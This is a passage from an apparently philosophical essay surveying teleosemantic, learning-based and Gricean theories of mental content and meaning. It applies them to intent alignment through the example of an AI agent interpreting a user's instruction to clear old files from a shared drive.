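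Her theory allows for error. In some colour illusions, a thing that is not red triggers RED, and the viewer misrepresents it. However, the theory seems to give Dretske's bacteria a less interesting content than he had hoped for. On the most natural reading, the magnetosomes cannot have the function of responding to the mud, because the magnetic field turns them and the mud does not.

Some critics doubt that the clause about means fits Neander's basic idea. Others object to her requirement that only a cause of a representation can be part of its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ganson points out that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that are statistically but not causally related to it. Neander's theory therefore has trouble explaining how we see distance, as we seem to do.

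Neander meant her theory to have a limited scope. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* quotes her aim of solving "the part of Brentano's problem that is within reach", meaning perception that does not involve concepts. Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* describes the scope in much the same way. Future events do not cause thoughts about them, so a causal theory of this kind could not simply be extended to plans. Dana's instruction is therefore well outside the theory's scope.

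### Papineau: desires first

Papineau's version is the most promising for intent alignment because it begins with desires. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter from 1993, he observes that desires have their own disjunction problem. A desire has many results, some unintended. If a desire were for whatever it brings about, Dana's desire for a tidy drive would be partly a desire to lose the lawyers' evidence.

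On Papineau's solution, a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that led some past selection process to favour the ability to form desires of that type. That process may be natural selection or learning during the person's lifetime. Thirst, for example, is a desire for water because its function is to get water into the body.

Beliefs get their content from desires. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. Suppose someone wants food and goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. The belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which her trip will succeed.

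Papineau explains the content of desires before that of beliefs because beliefs have no characteristic results of their own. The belief that there is food in the fridge sends a hungry person to the kitchen and keeps a dieter out of it. When beliefs are true, they regularly help to satisfy whatever desires the person has.

There is also a logical reason for starting with desires. If we define truth as what guarantees satisfaction, and satisfaction as what results from acting on true beliefs, the definitions are circular and fix neither. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. Suppose we reinterpret all of a person's beliefs and desires about tea as being about coffee. If there were coffee in the tin, opening it would help to satisfy a desire for coffee, so the new interpretation fits the definitions as well as the old one. Selection rules out such reinterpretations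 by fixing satisfaction conditions independently of truth.

One objection is that false beliefs can be useful. Natural selection may have disposed people to believe that they will not be injured in a fight they cannot avoid, so that they don't flinch. If a belief represents the conditions in which it is biologically supposed to occur, this one would seem to be true even when the fighter is about to be hurt. Papineau replies that such a belief has a special purpose, preventing flinching, in addition to the normal purpose of all beliefs, which is to satisfy desires. Only the normal purpose, he says, fixes content. He imagines Cuthbert Coward, who would rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he fights and gets hurt. The belief achieves its special purpose but not its normal one, because Cuthbert does not get what he wants.

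Another difficulty is that people act on many beliefs at once. The trip to the fridge depends on beliefs about where the fridge is as well as what is in it. Papineau therefore assigns truth conditions to all of a person's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Even then, true beliefs don't guarantee success, because an action may also depend on gravity or oxygen, which the person may have no beliefs about. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that Papineau must modify the account further, but that it is unclear how.

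In 2016, he gave a more general version that also covers creatures without beliefs and desires. Suppose a consumer whose purpose is to achieve E responds to R with behaviour B. Then R represents whatever condition ensures that B causes E. E need not be survival, since a part of an organism can have a more specific function, just as the heart's function is to pump blood.

### The frog

A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark things that move across its field of view. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues first described the mechanism, and philosophers have argued ever since about the content of the brain state that links seeing to snapping.

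On Millikan's theory, the state means that there is frog food at that place and time. The consumer is the mechanism that controls the tongue, and its function is to feed the frog. The snaps that fed the frog in the past did so because the thing in front of it was food. Whether the food was dark made no difference to its nutritional value.

On Neander's theory, the state means that something small, dark and moving is there. The producer is the frog's visual system, which is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutritional value. Selection favoured the response to small, dark, moving things because they were often food, but that only explains why the response was useful.

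Suppose a frog snaps at 100 small, dark, moving things, of which 70 are insects and 30 are airgun pellets. On Millikan's theory, the frog misrepresented the world 30 times, and on Neander's it never did. Neander accepts that frogs can make mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, which are not small, dark, moving things. But a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet is working as it should, and Neander finds it strange to say that it has made an error.

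Both sides can defend their choice by appeal to what content is supposed to explain. Neander points to theories of vision, which treat the brain as representing the surface features of things before anything deeper. Millikan asks how a tortoise could represent food if a representation had to be about its causes, since being nutritious is invisible. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, reports that Manolo Martínez describes the choice as a trade-off. The content "small, dark, moving thing" makes the frog's state as likely as possible to be true, and in the example it is true 100% of the time. The content "frog food" makes a true state as valuable as possible to the frog, because every true "frog food" state comes with a meal, compared with only 70% of true "small, dark, moving thing" states.

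Each theory also tends towards an implausible extreme. Snapping at a fly does not help a frog if the fly carries a disease, so Millikan's theory may imply that the frog's state means *uninfected food*. Neander's own example was the male hoverfly. Chasing a female helped to pass on his genes only if she was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's theory a male that chased an infertile female would be misrepresenting her. Millikan replied that a state's content must be something its producer can detect, and hoverflies can't detect the future. Martínez disputes whether that rules out these contents. Neander's theory risks the opposite extreme, where the frog's state is about patterns of light or activity in the retina. The clause about means is there to prevent this, but several critics think it fails.

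### Properties that always occur together

Fodor raised a problem in 1990 that seems to undermine all these contents. If every fly in the frog's environment is a small, dark, moving thing, and vice versa, then snapping at flies is exactly as good for the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things. So we can describe the detector's function either way. But if the content of the frog's state depends on which description we choose, it is not a natural fact about the frog.

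A common reply uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *for* a property and selection *of* things that have it. Hearts that pump also make a noise, so there was selection of noisy hearts, but there was selection for pumping, because pumping kept animals alive. Two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes the selection. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* argues that both defenders and critics of this reply have misused the distinction.

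Neander and Millikan apply the causal point to different effects. Neander applies it to triggering the frog's visual system, which a fly does because of how it looks, not because it is a fly. Millikan applies it to feeding the frog, which a fly does because it is food, whatever its species or colour. Each theory therefore gives a single answer even in Fodor's imaginary environment.

Causation cannot settle which effect determines content, however, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In an example of Neander's, an altered form of haemoglobin helps antelopes take up more oxygen, which lets them graze on higher ground, which improves their diet, health and chances of reproducing. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin for all these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector helped frogs to respond to certain shapes, to catch insects and to be well fed. The problem would remain even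 in an environment full of pellets, where many things with the right shape are not insects. To pick one content from the chain, a theorist has to add a principle, such as Millikan's focus on the consumer or Neander's on causal sensitivity.

Papineau's principle is to look at the specific function of the system as a whole. He takes this to be catching flying insects, so he thinks the state means that there is a flying insect. Bergman asks why the function isn't to catch flying insects *that are not poisonous*, given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison. Dretske's 1986 theory denies determinate content to creatures that cannot learn. Other proposals include *small, dark, moving food*, from Nicholas Agar, and *fly*, from Martínez. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that none of the existing solutions works and offers another.

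Bergman doubts that there is a problem to solve. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. All of these contents come from the same history, and he thinks none of them is the state's only content. He compares this to vagueness, since "bald" has a meaning even though there may be no fact about whether a man with a little hair is bald. The frog's state still can't mean just anything. Pellets may often trigger it, but *pellet* is not a candidate, because snapping at pellets never helped a frog. He also argues that the best explanation for the lack of agreement among experts, even about what the right answer would look like, is that there is no single right answer.

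That last argument seems weak to me as stated, since people may disagree about frogs simply because they have no firm intuitions about them. Bergman's position doesn't depend on it, though. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), he gave up part of the comparison with vagueness and concluded that the frog's case is most likely not the same phenomenon. But he still held that a theory with some indeterminacy can explain what we want content to explain, such as why error is possible and why behaviour makes sense.

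Indeterminacy is harmless in the frog's case partly because the frog snaps either way. But if Dana's intention were indeterminate between files past a certain age and files that nobody needs, the agent would have to choose, and one choice would delete the folder. Bergman thinks that human beliefs and desires escape the problem because they take part in inference, which even a simple teleosemantic theory can use to narrow their content. That seems plausible, since Dana would draw different conclusions from "it's old" and from "nobody needs it". But then her reasoning narrows the content, and evolution supplies only the starting point.

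### Dana's thirst and Dana's shared drive

Suppose Dana is thirsty and asks an agent to get her something to drink. Teleosemantics gives the agent a target, because her thirst has the function of getting water into her body, whatever she says or the agent believes. If the agent brings her a bottle of hand sanitiser, it has misinterpreted her. The theory also covers simple perceptual contents, such as edges, colours and perhaps danger, which her ancestors' brains needed to represent.

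But no ancestor of Dana's left more children because they could represent shared drives. *Learning and Selection* makes the same point with beliefs about protons and about jaffas, an orange-flavoured sweet. Critics of Papineau have produced similar cases for desires, such as John's wish to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. No selection process ever favoured that wish for its results.

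A desire with an evolutionary history could help to explain why Dana gave the instruction, but it doesn't determine which files the agent should delete. Papineau mentions social esteem as something that motivations may aim at, and perhaps Dana wants a tidy drive so that her colleagues will think well of her. If the content of her intention were esteem, though, the instruction would no longer be about files. An agent that aimed at winning her esteem might keep the folder, which seems right, but it might also leave the drive alone and send her colleagues a flattering email about her.

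Papineau has a better option, which resembles Fodor's. Basic beliefs and desires could give content to the concepts they contain, and people could then recombine those concepts into desires that nobody has had before. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this on his behalf and adds that someone would have to spell it out. It would explain how John can want to bury something under a tree, if he already has the concepts of burying and of trees, but not how anyone acquired the concept of an iPhone, unless that concept is a combination of older ones.

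Millikan's mapping rules have a similar limit. A rule can give content to a dance that no bee has performed before, because it covers every direction and distance. But the rule exists because generations of bees flew to the nectar. Any rule that connects Dana's thoughts with shared drives must have some other origin.

The table covers four of the five tests. The fifth is that a theory contain no unreduced normative term. All four theories pass it only if selection can fully explain words like "function" and "malfunction".

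| Theory | Error | Determinacy | New desires and intentions | Cases never considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1986 | Passes | Fails without learning; disputed with it | Not covered | Not covered |
| Millikan | Passes | Passes, if overly specific contents can be excluded | Not from natural selection alone | Partial: a mapping rule extends to new cases of the same kind |
| Neander | Passes | Passes, if the clause about means works | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
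| Papineau | Passes | Disputed, because a desire has a chain of effects | Only with learning, or by combining concepts | Not from natural selection alone |

These theories improve on the causal ones mainly in the first column, since they explain error without a teacher or an undefined "normal". They do worse than Fodor's on new desires, because natural selection works over generations and Dana formed her intention this morning. Teleosemanticists have several ways to deal with new desires. Millikan argues that a new item can take its function from the mechanism that produced it, and Nicholas Shea counts learning and contributions to survival as well as natural selection. Papineau relies on learning, which would have to give Dana's concept of a shared drive its content within a few years at the office, as natural selection did for thirst over generations.

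## Learning as the source of content for new desires and intentions

John's wish to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree is a problem for Papineau because nothing in John's ancestry or past has favoured it for its results. Two other counterexamples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy look harder to answer. Some people want to die, and though that desire is not new, dying doesn't improve anyone's fitness and nobody can learn to want it by finding it rewarding. People also want sunny weather and benefit when they get it, but wanting it has never helped to bring it about.

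Dana's intention to have the old files cleared off the shared drive is most like John's wish, because it is new but she can act on it. Learning is the obvious place to look for the intention's content, since it can change what a person responds to within weeks. Several accounts of how learning could give a state its content differ in how they treat new desires.

### Dretske: how learning recruits a state

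By 1988, Dretske no longer seems to have required learning for all content, but he still thought that a creature had to learn in order to have the kind of content that explains its behaviour. His main example was instrumental conditioning, in which an animal comes to repeat actions that bring a reward.

Suppose a red bar appears on Dana's screen when the shared drive is nearly full, which also slows down her computer. In her first weeks at the office, she sometimes deletes files while the bar is showing, and the computer speeds up. When she deletes files at other times, nothing improves. Dretske's account would run as follows:

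1. Some state of Dana's brain indicates that the drive is nearly full, because it occurs when she sees the bar.
2. Deleting files brings a reward when the drive is nearly full, and not otherwise.
3. Conditioning makes the brain state a cause of deleting files. It does so because of what the state indicates, since a link between deleting files and some unrelated state would not have paid off.
4. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating that the drive is nearly full, and so represents that it is. If a software fault later makes the bar appear, Dana misrepresents the drive.

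This improves on Dretske's 1981 theory, which Fodor attacked by arguing that only a teacher's intentions could stop a child's bird-state from meaning *bird or aeroplane*. In Dana's case the feedback comes from a computer, which has no intentions. If a few false alarms had occurred in her first weeks, deleting files would not have helped on those occasions, so the false alarms wouldn't explain why the state came to control her behaviour. But Dretske's strict notion of indication makes this reply harder to give than it should be, because a state that sometimes occurred when the drive was not full would not have indicated a full drive at all.

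Dretske also had an account of desire, on which thirst is a desire for water because it is the condition in which water works as a reward. A thirsty rat will repeat an action that produced water, but a rat that has drunk its fill will not. Other desires come from beliefs about how to get such rewards, so a thirsty rat that has learned that a lever produces water also wants to press the lever. Dana's intention fits this pattern if she wants a faster computer and believes that clearing out old files will give her one. John's wish fits only if he wants to bury the phone as a way of getting something else he wants. If he simply wants the phone to be under the tree, Dretske's account of derived desires doesn't explain his wish.

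### Shea: outcomes that feedback stabilises

Nicholas Shea's theory (2018) starts from what a whole system achieves, not from a single state inside it. The system must produce some outcome *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different external conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a plant that closes its flowers only in response to temperature does not meet this condition, but one that also closes them in response to light just about does. The outcome must also be *stabilised*, meaning that having produced it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by having kept the organism alive. The system must also achieve the outcome by using internal parts that carry information about its environment or mirror the environment's structure.

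On Shea's account, learning from feedback can create functions that have no evolutionary history. In a typical experiment, a participant learns to press F on seeing one picture and J on seeing another, and earns points that she can later exchange for money. Each success makes her more likely to press the same key when she next sees that picture, so her key-pressing acquires the function of earning points. This explanation doesn't depend on why people find money rewarding. Learned functions can even conflict with evolutionary ones. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain acquires a new function, although pressing the lever does nothing for its survival or reproduction.

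Shea's critics argue that he counts too many systems as having representations, or that the line he draws has little explanatory importance. His theory may also share Millikan's problem of overly specific contents. A more basic limit for Dana's purposes is that Shea deliberately sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which he expects to need one or more different theories. His account might cover the systems that guide Dana's hand to the mouse, but he doesn't offer it as an account of what she intends to do with the files.

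### Garson: selection among synapses

Garson and Papineau argue in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that learning is itself a kind of selection among connections in the brain. In their simplified example, a rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons tends to respond to red things and another to blue things, and each connects through a synapse to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food when it eats a red thing and nothing when it tries a blue one. As a result, the synapse from the "red" neuron survives and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears.

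The surviving synapse now has the function of causing the rat to eat, because that effect explains why it survived. On the approach Millikan and Papineau favour, the synapse's activity represents that something edible is present, since that is when eating succeeds. Neander would say that it represents something red. The dispute about the frog therefore extends to learned states, but both sides can agree that the rat has acquired a representation that none of its ancestors needed.

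Some evidence suggests that real brains work in a similar way. Rats that can stimulate certain dopamine neurons in their own midbrains keep doing so. On a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. The signal may then strengthen the synapses that just helped produce the behaviour, though Garson and Papineau acknowledge that scientists understand this step less well.

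The objection from *Learning and Selection* about rocks on a beach applies here. Synapses persist or disappear without leaving copies of themselves. If that is enough for a function, the rocks' hardness would seem to have one too. Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks do not compete, since how fast one wears away does not affect how fast another does. Synapses can compete for the same target. Selection among them can also build on its earlier results, as when a nerve fibre in a zebrafish wins one connection and then sends out branches that form others.

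The reply about competition seems enough to exclude the rocks, but it leaves the theory depending on details of the brain that nobody would mention in explaining what Dana meant. If her brain learned by gradually adjusting connections that did not compete, it is hard to believe that her concepts would have a different content, or none. Garson and Papineau can avoid this result by appealing to another source of functions, which they already need for learning that does not depend on reward.

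### Millikan: derived and adapted functions

In classical conditioning, a dog that hears a bell before it gets food learns to expect food when it hears the bell. The connection forms because neurons that respond to the bell and neurons that respond to food are active together, whether or not it is useful. Since the connection isn't selected for its effects, Garson and Papineau turn to Millikan's notion of a derived function.

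An octopus can change the pattern on its skin to match its surroundings. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that does this because it produces camouflage, so producing camouflage is what Millikan calls the mechanism's *direct proper function*. Each pattern has a *derived proper function*, because the mechanism performs its own function by producing patterns that hide the octopus. The pattern produced on a particular patch of sea floor also has an *adapted* function, which is to hide the octopus against that patch. It can have this function even if no octopus has ever rested on sea floor of that colour before, because the particular function comes from a general one together with the present circumstances.

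The same reasoning applies to learning mechanisms. If the mechanism behind classical conditioning has the function of picking up whatever regularities an animal meets, the dog's new connection has the derived function of representing that food follows the bell. In her account of concepts, Millikan proposes that people have more specialised mechanisms, one of which might have the function of recognising individuals by their faces. When Dana meets a new colleague, this mechanism acquires the more specific function of recognising that colleague, so Dana can have thoughts about someone who played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

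This works best when the mechanism is specialised. A mechanism for recognising faces gives a fairly definite purpose to each state it produces. But nobody inherits a mechanism for recognising shared drives, so Dana has to rely on general learning. The function of a general learning mechanism is much vaguer, such as picking up useful patterns, and what she sees on her screen may contain many useful patterns.

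Millikan's later work has an answer to this, which Garson and Papineau describe without endorsing its details. People try out ways of keeping track of things and discard those that lead to contradictions. Suppose someone has a single concept for candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. He tastes some and judges that it is sweet, then later tastes some more and judges that it is not. Because the judgements conflict, he splits the concept in two or gives it up. Dana could acquire a concept of the shared drive in this way. If she starts by confusing it with her own drive, she will find herself judging that the same drive is both full and nearly empty. She learns from the conflict that there are two drives, without any reward and without a teacher who already has the concept. But she needs other concepts, such as *full*, and a grasp of negation to learn this way, so this can't be how all content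 begins.

### Papineau: recombining concepts

Learning may explain how John acquired the concepts of a phone and a magnolia tree, but it doesn't directly explain his wish, because he has never had one like it before. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, on Papineau's behalf, that people form such wishes by recombining concepts that already have content. This reply also deals with the other two counterexamples. A person can combine a concept of dying, learned from the deaths of others, with a concept of herself, even though that combination has never benefited anyone. Another can combine *tomorrow* with *sunny*, even though wanting sunshine has no effect on the weather. None of these desires needs its own function, because the functions belong to simpler states that contain the same concepts.

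This reply changes Papineau's theory, because only some basic desires are now for the effects they have the function of producing, and the theory has to specify which ones. Recombination also requires rules for how concepts fit together, since John's wish to have the phone under the tree contains the same concepts as a wish to have the tree under the phone. Millikan's mapping rules could distinguish the two wishes, if the functions of John's simpler thoughts determine the rules that his more complex ones follow. Given such rules, learning gives concepts their content, and recombination then gives content to wishes that nobody has had before.

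### Coffee and caffeine

If learning gives basic desires their content, that content should be clear at least for an ordinary habit. Suppose Dana disliked the taste of coffee at first, but the caffeine rewarded her, and after a few hundred cups she wants one every morning. One day a colleague makes her decaf without telling her. Does she get what she wants?

If content depends on what did the rewarding, the decaffeinated cup did not satisfy her desire. Caffeine explains why the habit formed, so the desire is for caffeine, and a caffeine tablet would have satisfied it. But one could equally say that the desire is for whatever caffeine does in her brain. Papineau's later rule picks the first effect in this chain, because it identifies a desire's content with its *specific function*, the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. That might be getting a cup of coffee, in which case the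 decaffeinated cup does satisfy her desire. A critic could reply that every cup that rewarded her contained caffeine, so the function was to get *caffeinated* coffee. The same problem arises over whether the frog's state is about food or uninfected food.

Garson and Papineau discuss the similar cases of alcohol, nicotine and cocaine, which cause high levels of dopamine release whether or not anything good has happened to the user. They regard this as a "rogue" selection process, a by-product of normal conditioning, which favours the connections that lead to the drug. The resulting behaviour has the function of leading people to seek the drug, even though that function isn't biologically designed. They also say that the rogue process selects for dopamine release itself, so one could say on their account that an addict's behaviour aims at dopamine, but Garson and Papineau say it aims at the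 drug. Their choice is sensible, since few smokers want dopamine under any description, but the history of selection alone doesn't seem to require it.

*Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (de Araujo et al., 2008) reports that mice without the cellular machinery for tasting sweetness still developed a strong preference for sugar solution because of its calories. Drinking it released dopamine in a region of the brain that usually responds to tasty food. Calories can therefore teach an animal to prefer a drink even when it can't taste what makes the drink rewarding. But the experiment doesn't settle whether the mice want calories or the drink that happens to contain them, because calories explain the preference either way.

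Giving Dana decaffeinated coffee for a month would not settle her case. If dopamine signals how a reward compares with what the brain expected, each cup would be a disappointment and the habit should fade. That would show that the habit depended on caffeine, but not that the cups had failed to satisfy her desire. What fulfils a desire can differ from what keeps it going, since people often get exactly what they wanted and then stop wanting it.

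Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire handles this better. On his theory, to desire something is to represent it in a way that treats it as a reward, so that the representation helps to drive the brain's reward-based learning. If Dana's brain treats the thought of coffee this way, she wants coffee. Caffeine may explain how her brain came to do so, but she doesn't want caffeine if she has never thought about it. The theory also explains how people can want sunny weather, since they can represent sunshine as a reward without being able to cause it. However, reward explains only why the representation of coffee is a desire, not why it represents coffee. Schroeder needs a separate theory of content for that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists him among those who combine a teleological theory of content with functions that don't depend on history.

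This suggests that an agent fetching Dana's coffee should treat her learning history as evidence about what she wants, not as the thing she wants. If she has heard of caffeine and drinks coffee to stay awake, she probably wants caffeinated coffee, because she believes that caffeine keeps her awake. If she has never heard of caffeine, an agent that brings her decaffeinated coffee has done what she wanted, though she may be unhappy with the result later that morning.

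### How much history content needs

Apart from Schroeder's, these accounts all make content depend on the past. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's *Swampman*, from 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the particles there form an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks like Davidson and greets his friends, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the usual teleological theories, his brain states therefore have no functions and no content. If a Swamp-Dana appeared at Dana's desk and typed the same instruction, she would mean nothing by it, so an agent would have no meaning to get right.

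Millikan and Neander accept this result. They hold that people's intuitions about Swampman are mistaken, much as people in 1700 could have imagined water that was not H2O, although no such thing is possible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) makes their view less strange with a comparison. If an exact replica of a man appears while he is having a heart attack, something is wrong with the man, because his heart is supposed to pump blood. Nothing is wrong with the replica in the same sense, because its heart was never supposed to do anything. If content depends on what mental states are supposed to do, the replica's thoughts have no content for the same reason.

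Papineau once gave this reply too. He changed his mind after a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them, given that they supposedly had no plans or desires. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau concluded that it would clearly be wrong. He now distinguishes the role of beliefs and desires in people's lives from the states that fill that role. He thinks states with a history of selection fill it in the actual world, but other states might fill it in an imaginary world, just as some liquid other than H2O might fill the lakes and quench people's thirst there. That possibility doesn't count against the claim that water is H2O, and he thinks Swampman doesn't count against teleosemantics either.

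Papineau concedes that actual Swamppeople would threaten his theory. Some critics think there are actual cases similar enough to matter. For example, the first animal in which a mutation produced a useful new detector behaved just as its offspring did, but only the offspring's detector had a history of selection. Papineau allows that a good theory can override a few awkward cases. He could also reply that the animal's own learning might soon give the detector a function, but that reply would not help if the response were fixed from birth.

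Papineau says that our moral and practical concerns follow the role rather than the history. In one of his cases, surgeons unwittingly replace a patient's faulty brain part with an implant that formed by accident overnight. If the implant restored all the patient's beliefs, it would be absurd for him to complain that it had no history of selection. The same goes for Swamp-Dana. For intent alignment, this means that if we would want an agent to respect her wishes, then history is not what makes a person's wishes worth respecting, though on Papineau's view it still gives those wishes their content in the actual world.

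Lalor thinks content needs history, but very little of it. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand raised to brush away a fly. If there is a fly, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving, and if there isn't, he stops. Lalor argues that after this brief contact his states are about the fly. If someone instead moved him from planet to planet every instant, before he could finish a single act of looking, he would have no contentful states at all. This is an attractive compromise, but a moment's contact with one fly does little to settle whether Swampman's state is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Long histories of selection were supposed to help with that kind of question.

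Other theorists reduce or remove the role of history in determining functions. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. He applies this only to the representations most directly involved in guiding action. Gualtiero Piccinini counts regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, such as survival, reproduction and helping relatives, as functions, and makes functions depend on the past much less than the usual theories do. Both proposals could suit scientists, who, as Cao observes, posit representations without worrying about where a system came from.

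Swampman may have functions on such a view, but almost anything would contribute to fitness in some circumstances, so Nanay has to say which circumstances count. Garson and Papineau also share Millikan's worry about malfunction. Neither proposal helps much with Dana's case, since clearing one set of files instead of another hardly affects her survival or her relatives.

### Dana's habit and Dana's intention

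Suppose Dana has cleared out the shared drive a dozen times before. If nobody ever complained and her computer sped up each time, the reward depended only on how much space she freed, not on how old the files were or whether anybody needed them. The function of her habit is then to free space, and an agent could perform it best by wiping the drive. If colleagues twice complained that she had deleted something they were using, and she has checked with them ever since, then feedback has shaped her habit to spare files that people need, and the forgotten folder should stay. If her manager instead praised her for deleting everything over five years old, whatever her colleagues said, the folder should go.

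These are factual differences, and an agent with access to old emails could find out which history actually happened. Unlike natural selection, learning can distinguish "past a certain age" from "no longer needed" if feedback has at some point depended on the difference. But the learning history settles only the function of Dana's habit, and her intention this morning might differ from that habit. For instance, she may have just read a new storage policy.

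The intention gets its content by recombination, from *old*, *file* and the other concepts in it. Her colleagues' complaints could have changed her concept of *old*, by teaching her that a file in use does not count as old. They could also have left the concept alone and taught her that people get angry when she deletes certain old files. She would behave much the same either way, but in the second case the exception belongs to her beliefs about her colleagues and not to the content of "old files".

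| Account | Error | Determinacy | New desires and intentions | Cases never considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske, 1988 | Passes | Partial: depends on what feedback distinguished | Passes for means to things already wanted | Not covered |
| Shea; Garson's neural selection | Passes | Partial, for the same reason | Covers learned habits; Shea sets desires aside | Partial: a habit extends to similar cases |
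| Millikan's derived functions | Passes | Better for specialised mechanisms | Passes if the mechanism's function is specific enough | Partial: the function adapts to circumstances |
| Recombined concepts | Passes | Only as definite as the concepts | Passes, given rules of combination | Partial: unspoken exceptions drop out |

Millikan's approach offers a way to restore the exception. The mechanism that forms intentions presumably has the function of getting people what they want. Dana wants a fast computer and wants to stay out of legal trouble, so in her present circumstances the adapted function of her intention would be to have the drive cleared without losing the evidence. She would probably prefer this outcome, and the agent could work towards it without knowing whether she had ever thought about the folder.

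But it would make the content of an intention whatever best served the person's other desires, and people sometimes intend things that don't serve those desires. Dana could knowingly decide to delete evidence even though doing so was against her interests, and an agent that kept the folder would then frustrate her intention. A derived function has to allow for foolish intentions if it is to determine what she intended rather than what would have been good for her. It could do so by following the mapping rule for the concepts she used, but the unspoken exception would then be lost again. So learning can give Dana's one-off intention a content, and a fairly definite one if past feedback separated a file's age from whether she needed it. But that content definitely includes or excludes the folder only if her concept of an old file already does.

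## How intentions and conventions give an instruction its meaning

An agent can infer Dana's intention only from her sentence, "Clear the old files off the shared drive", and whatever else it knows about her and her office. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix 2022) compares aligning an AI to what economists call a principal-agent problem. For example, a customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, but the grocer may want to get rid of items close to their expiry date, and the customer cannot watch him choose. LaCroix thinks such problems arise mainly because one side knows things the other does not, so solving them requires a way to pass on information. He concludes that robust alignment is impossible without language, because nothing else can carry enough information.

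Language can do this partly because it is compositional. The meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and how they combine, so Dana can use familiar words to give an instruction nobody has given before. LaCroix's conclusion may be too strong, since an agent can also learn about Dana's wishes from what she does. Still, her eight-word instruction is much the quickest way to get the files cleared, and how those words convey what she means needs explaining.

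### The sentence and the speaker

*Sentence meaning* is what a sentence means in a language, whoever utters it. *Speaker meaning* is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. The two differ when Dana types "the shared drive" by mistake and means her own drive. They can also differ without a mistake. If she writes "The shared drive is nearly full" to the agent, the sentence only describes the drive, but she probably means that the agent should do something about it.

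The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *conversational implicature* for what a hearer can work out from the way someone says something, beyond what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) repeats his example of a driver who says he is low on petrol and someone who answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the other person thinks it is open. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, for instance by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

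The same test applies to the forgotten folder. "Clear the old files off the shared drive, including any that people still need" is an odd instruction but not a contradictory one, so the English sentence without that last clause contains no exception for files that people need. If Dana's instruction did exclude the folder, it was because of something she meant, perhaps by using "old" in her own way.

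### Grice's analysis of a request

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) tries to explain speaker meaning in terms of what a speaker intends to bring about in an audience. Grice asks what separates telling someone something from merely getting them to think it. A man who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder may intend the detective to suspect B, but he doesn't mean anything by leaving it there, because he doesn't intend the detective to recognise that intention.

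An open intention is not enough either. Suppose you show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Even if you don't hide what you want him to conclude, the photograph would have persuaded him just as well if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he thinks you are trying to inform him and not just doodling. Grice held that you mean something by showing the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

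Grice treated requests in the same way. If he wants a greedy visitor to leave, he can throw a pound note out of the window, but that doesn't tell the visitor to go. Pointing at the door does, because it relies on the visitor seeing what Grice wants. On this analysis, Dana means that the agent should clear the old files if, in writing her sentence, she intends:

1. that the agent clear the old files;
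2. that the agent recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the agent's reason for clearing them.

Dana could get the agent to delete old files without asking it to do anything, by lowering the drive's storage limit so that it had to delete them to keep working. If she did this secretly, she would intend the agent to delete the files but would be hiding that intention. If she did it openly, the agent would know her intention, but it would delete the files because of the limit and not because of her wishes.

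According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Grice revised the analysis in 1968. In the revised version, someone who makes a request intends the hearer to *form an intention* to do something, and hopes that the hearer will then do it. If the agent sets out to clear the files but a locked folder stops it, Dana's request has still had its intended effect. This fits well with Christiano's definition of alignment, which is about what an AI is trying to do.

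Grice also required the effect to be something within the audience's control. A man might blush involuntarily whenever he recognises that someone's grunt is a signal for him to blush. Grice did not think the grunt would mean anything, because recognising the intention would cause the blush without giving him a reason to blush. When Dana types a delete command into an ordinary program, she doesn't expect it to recognise her intentions, so on this analysis she is operating the program, not telling it something. She can mean something by an instruction to an AI agent only if she expects the agent to act on its view of what she intends. People who write to agents in ordinary sentences probably do expect this.

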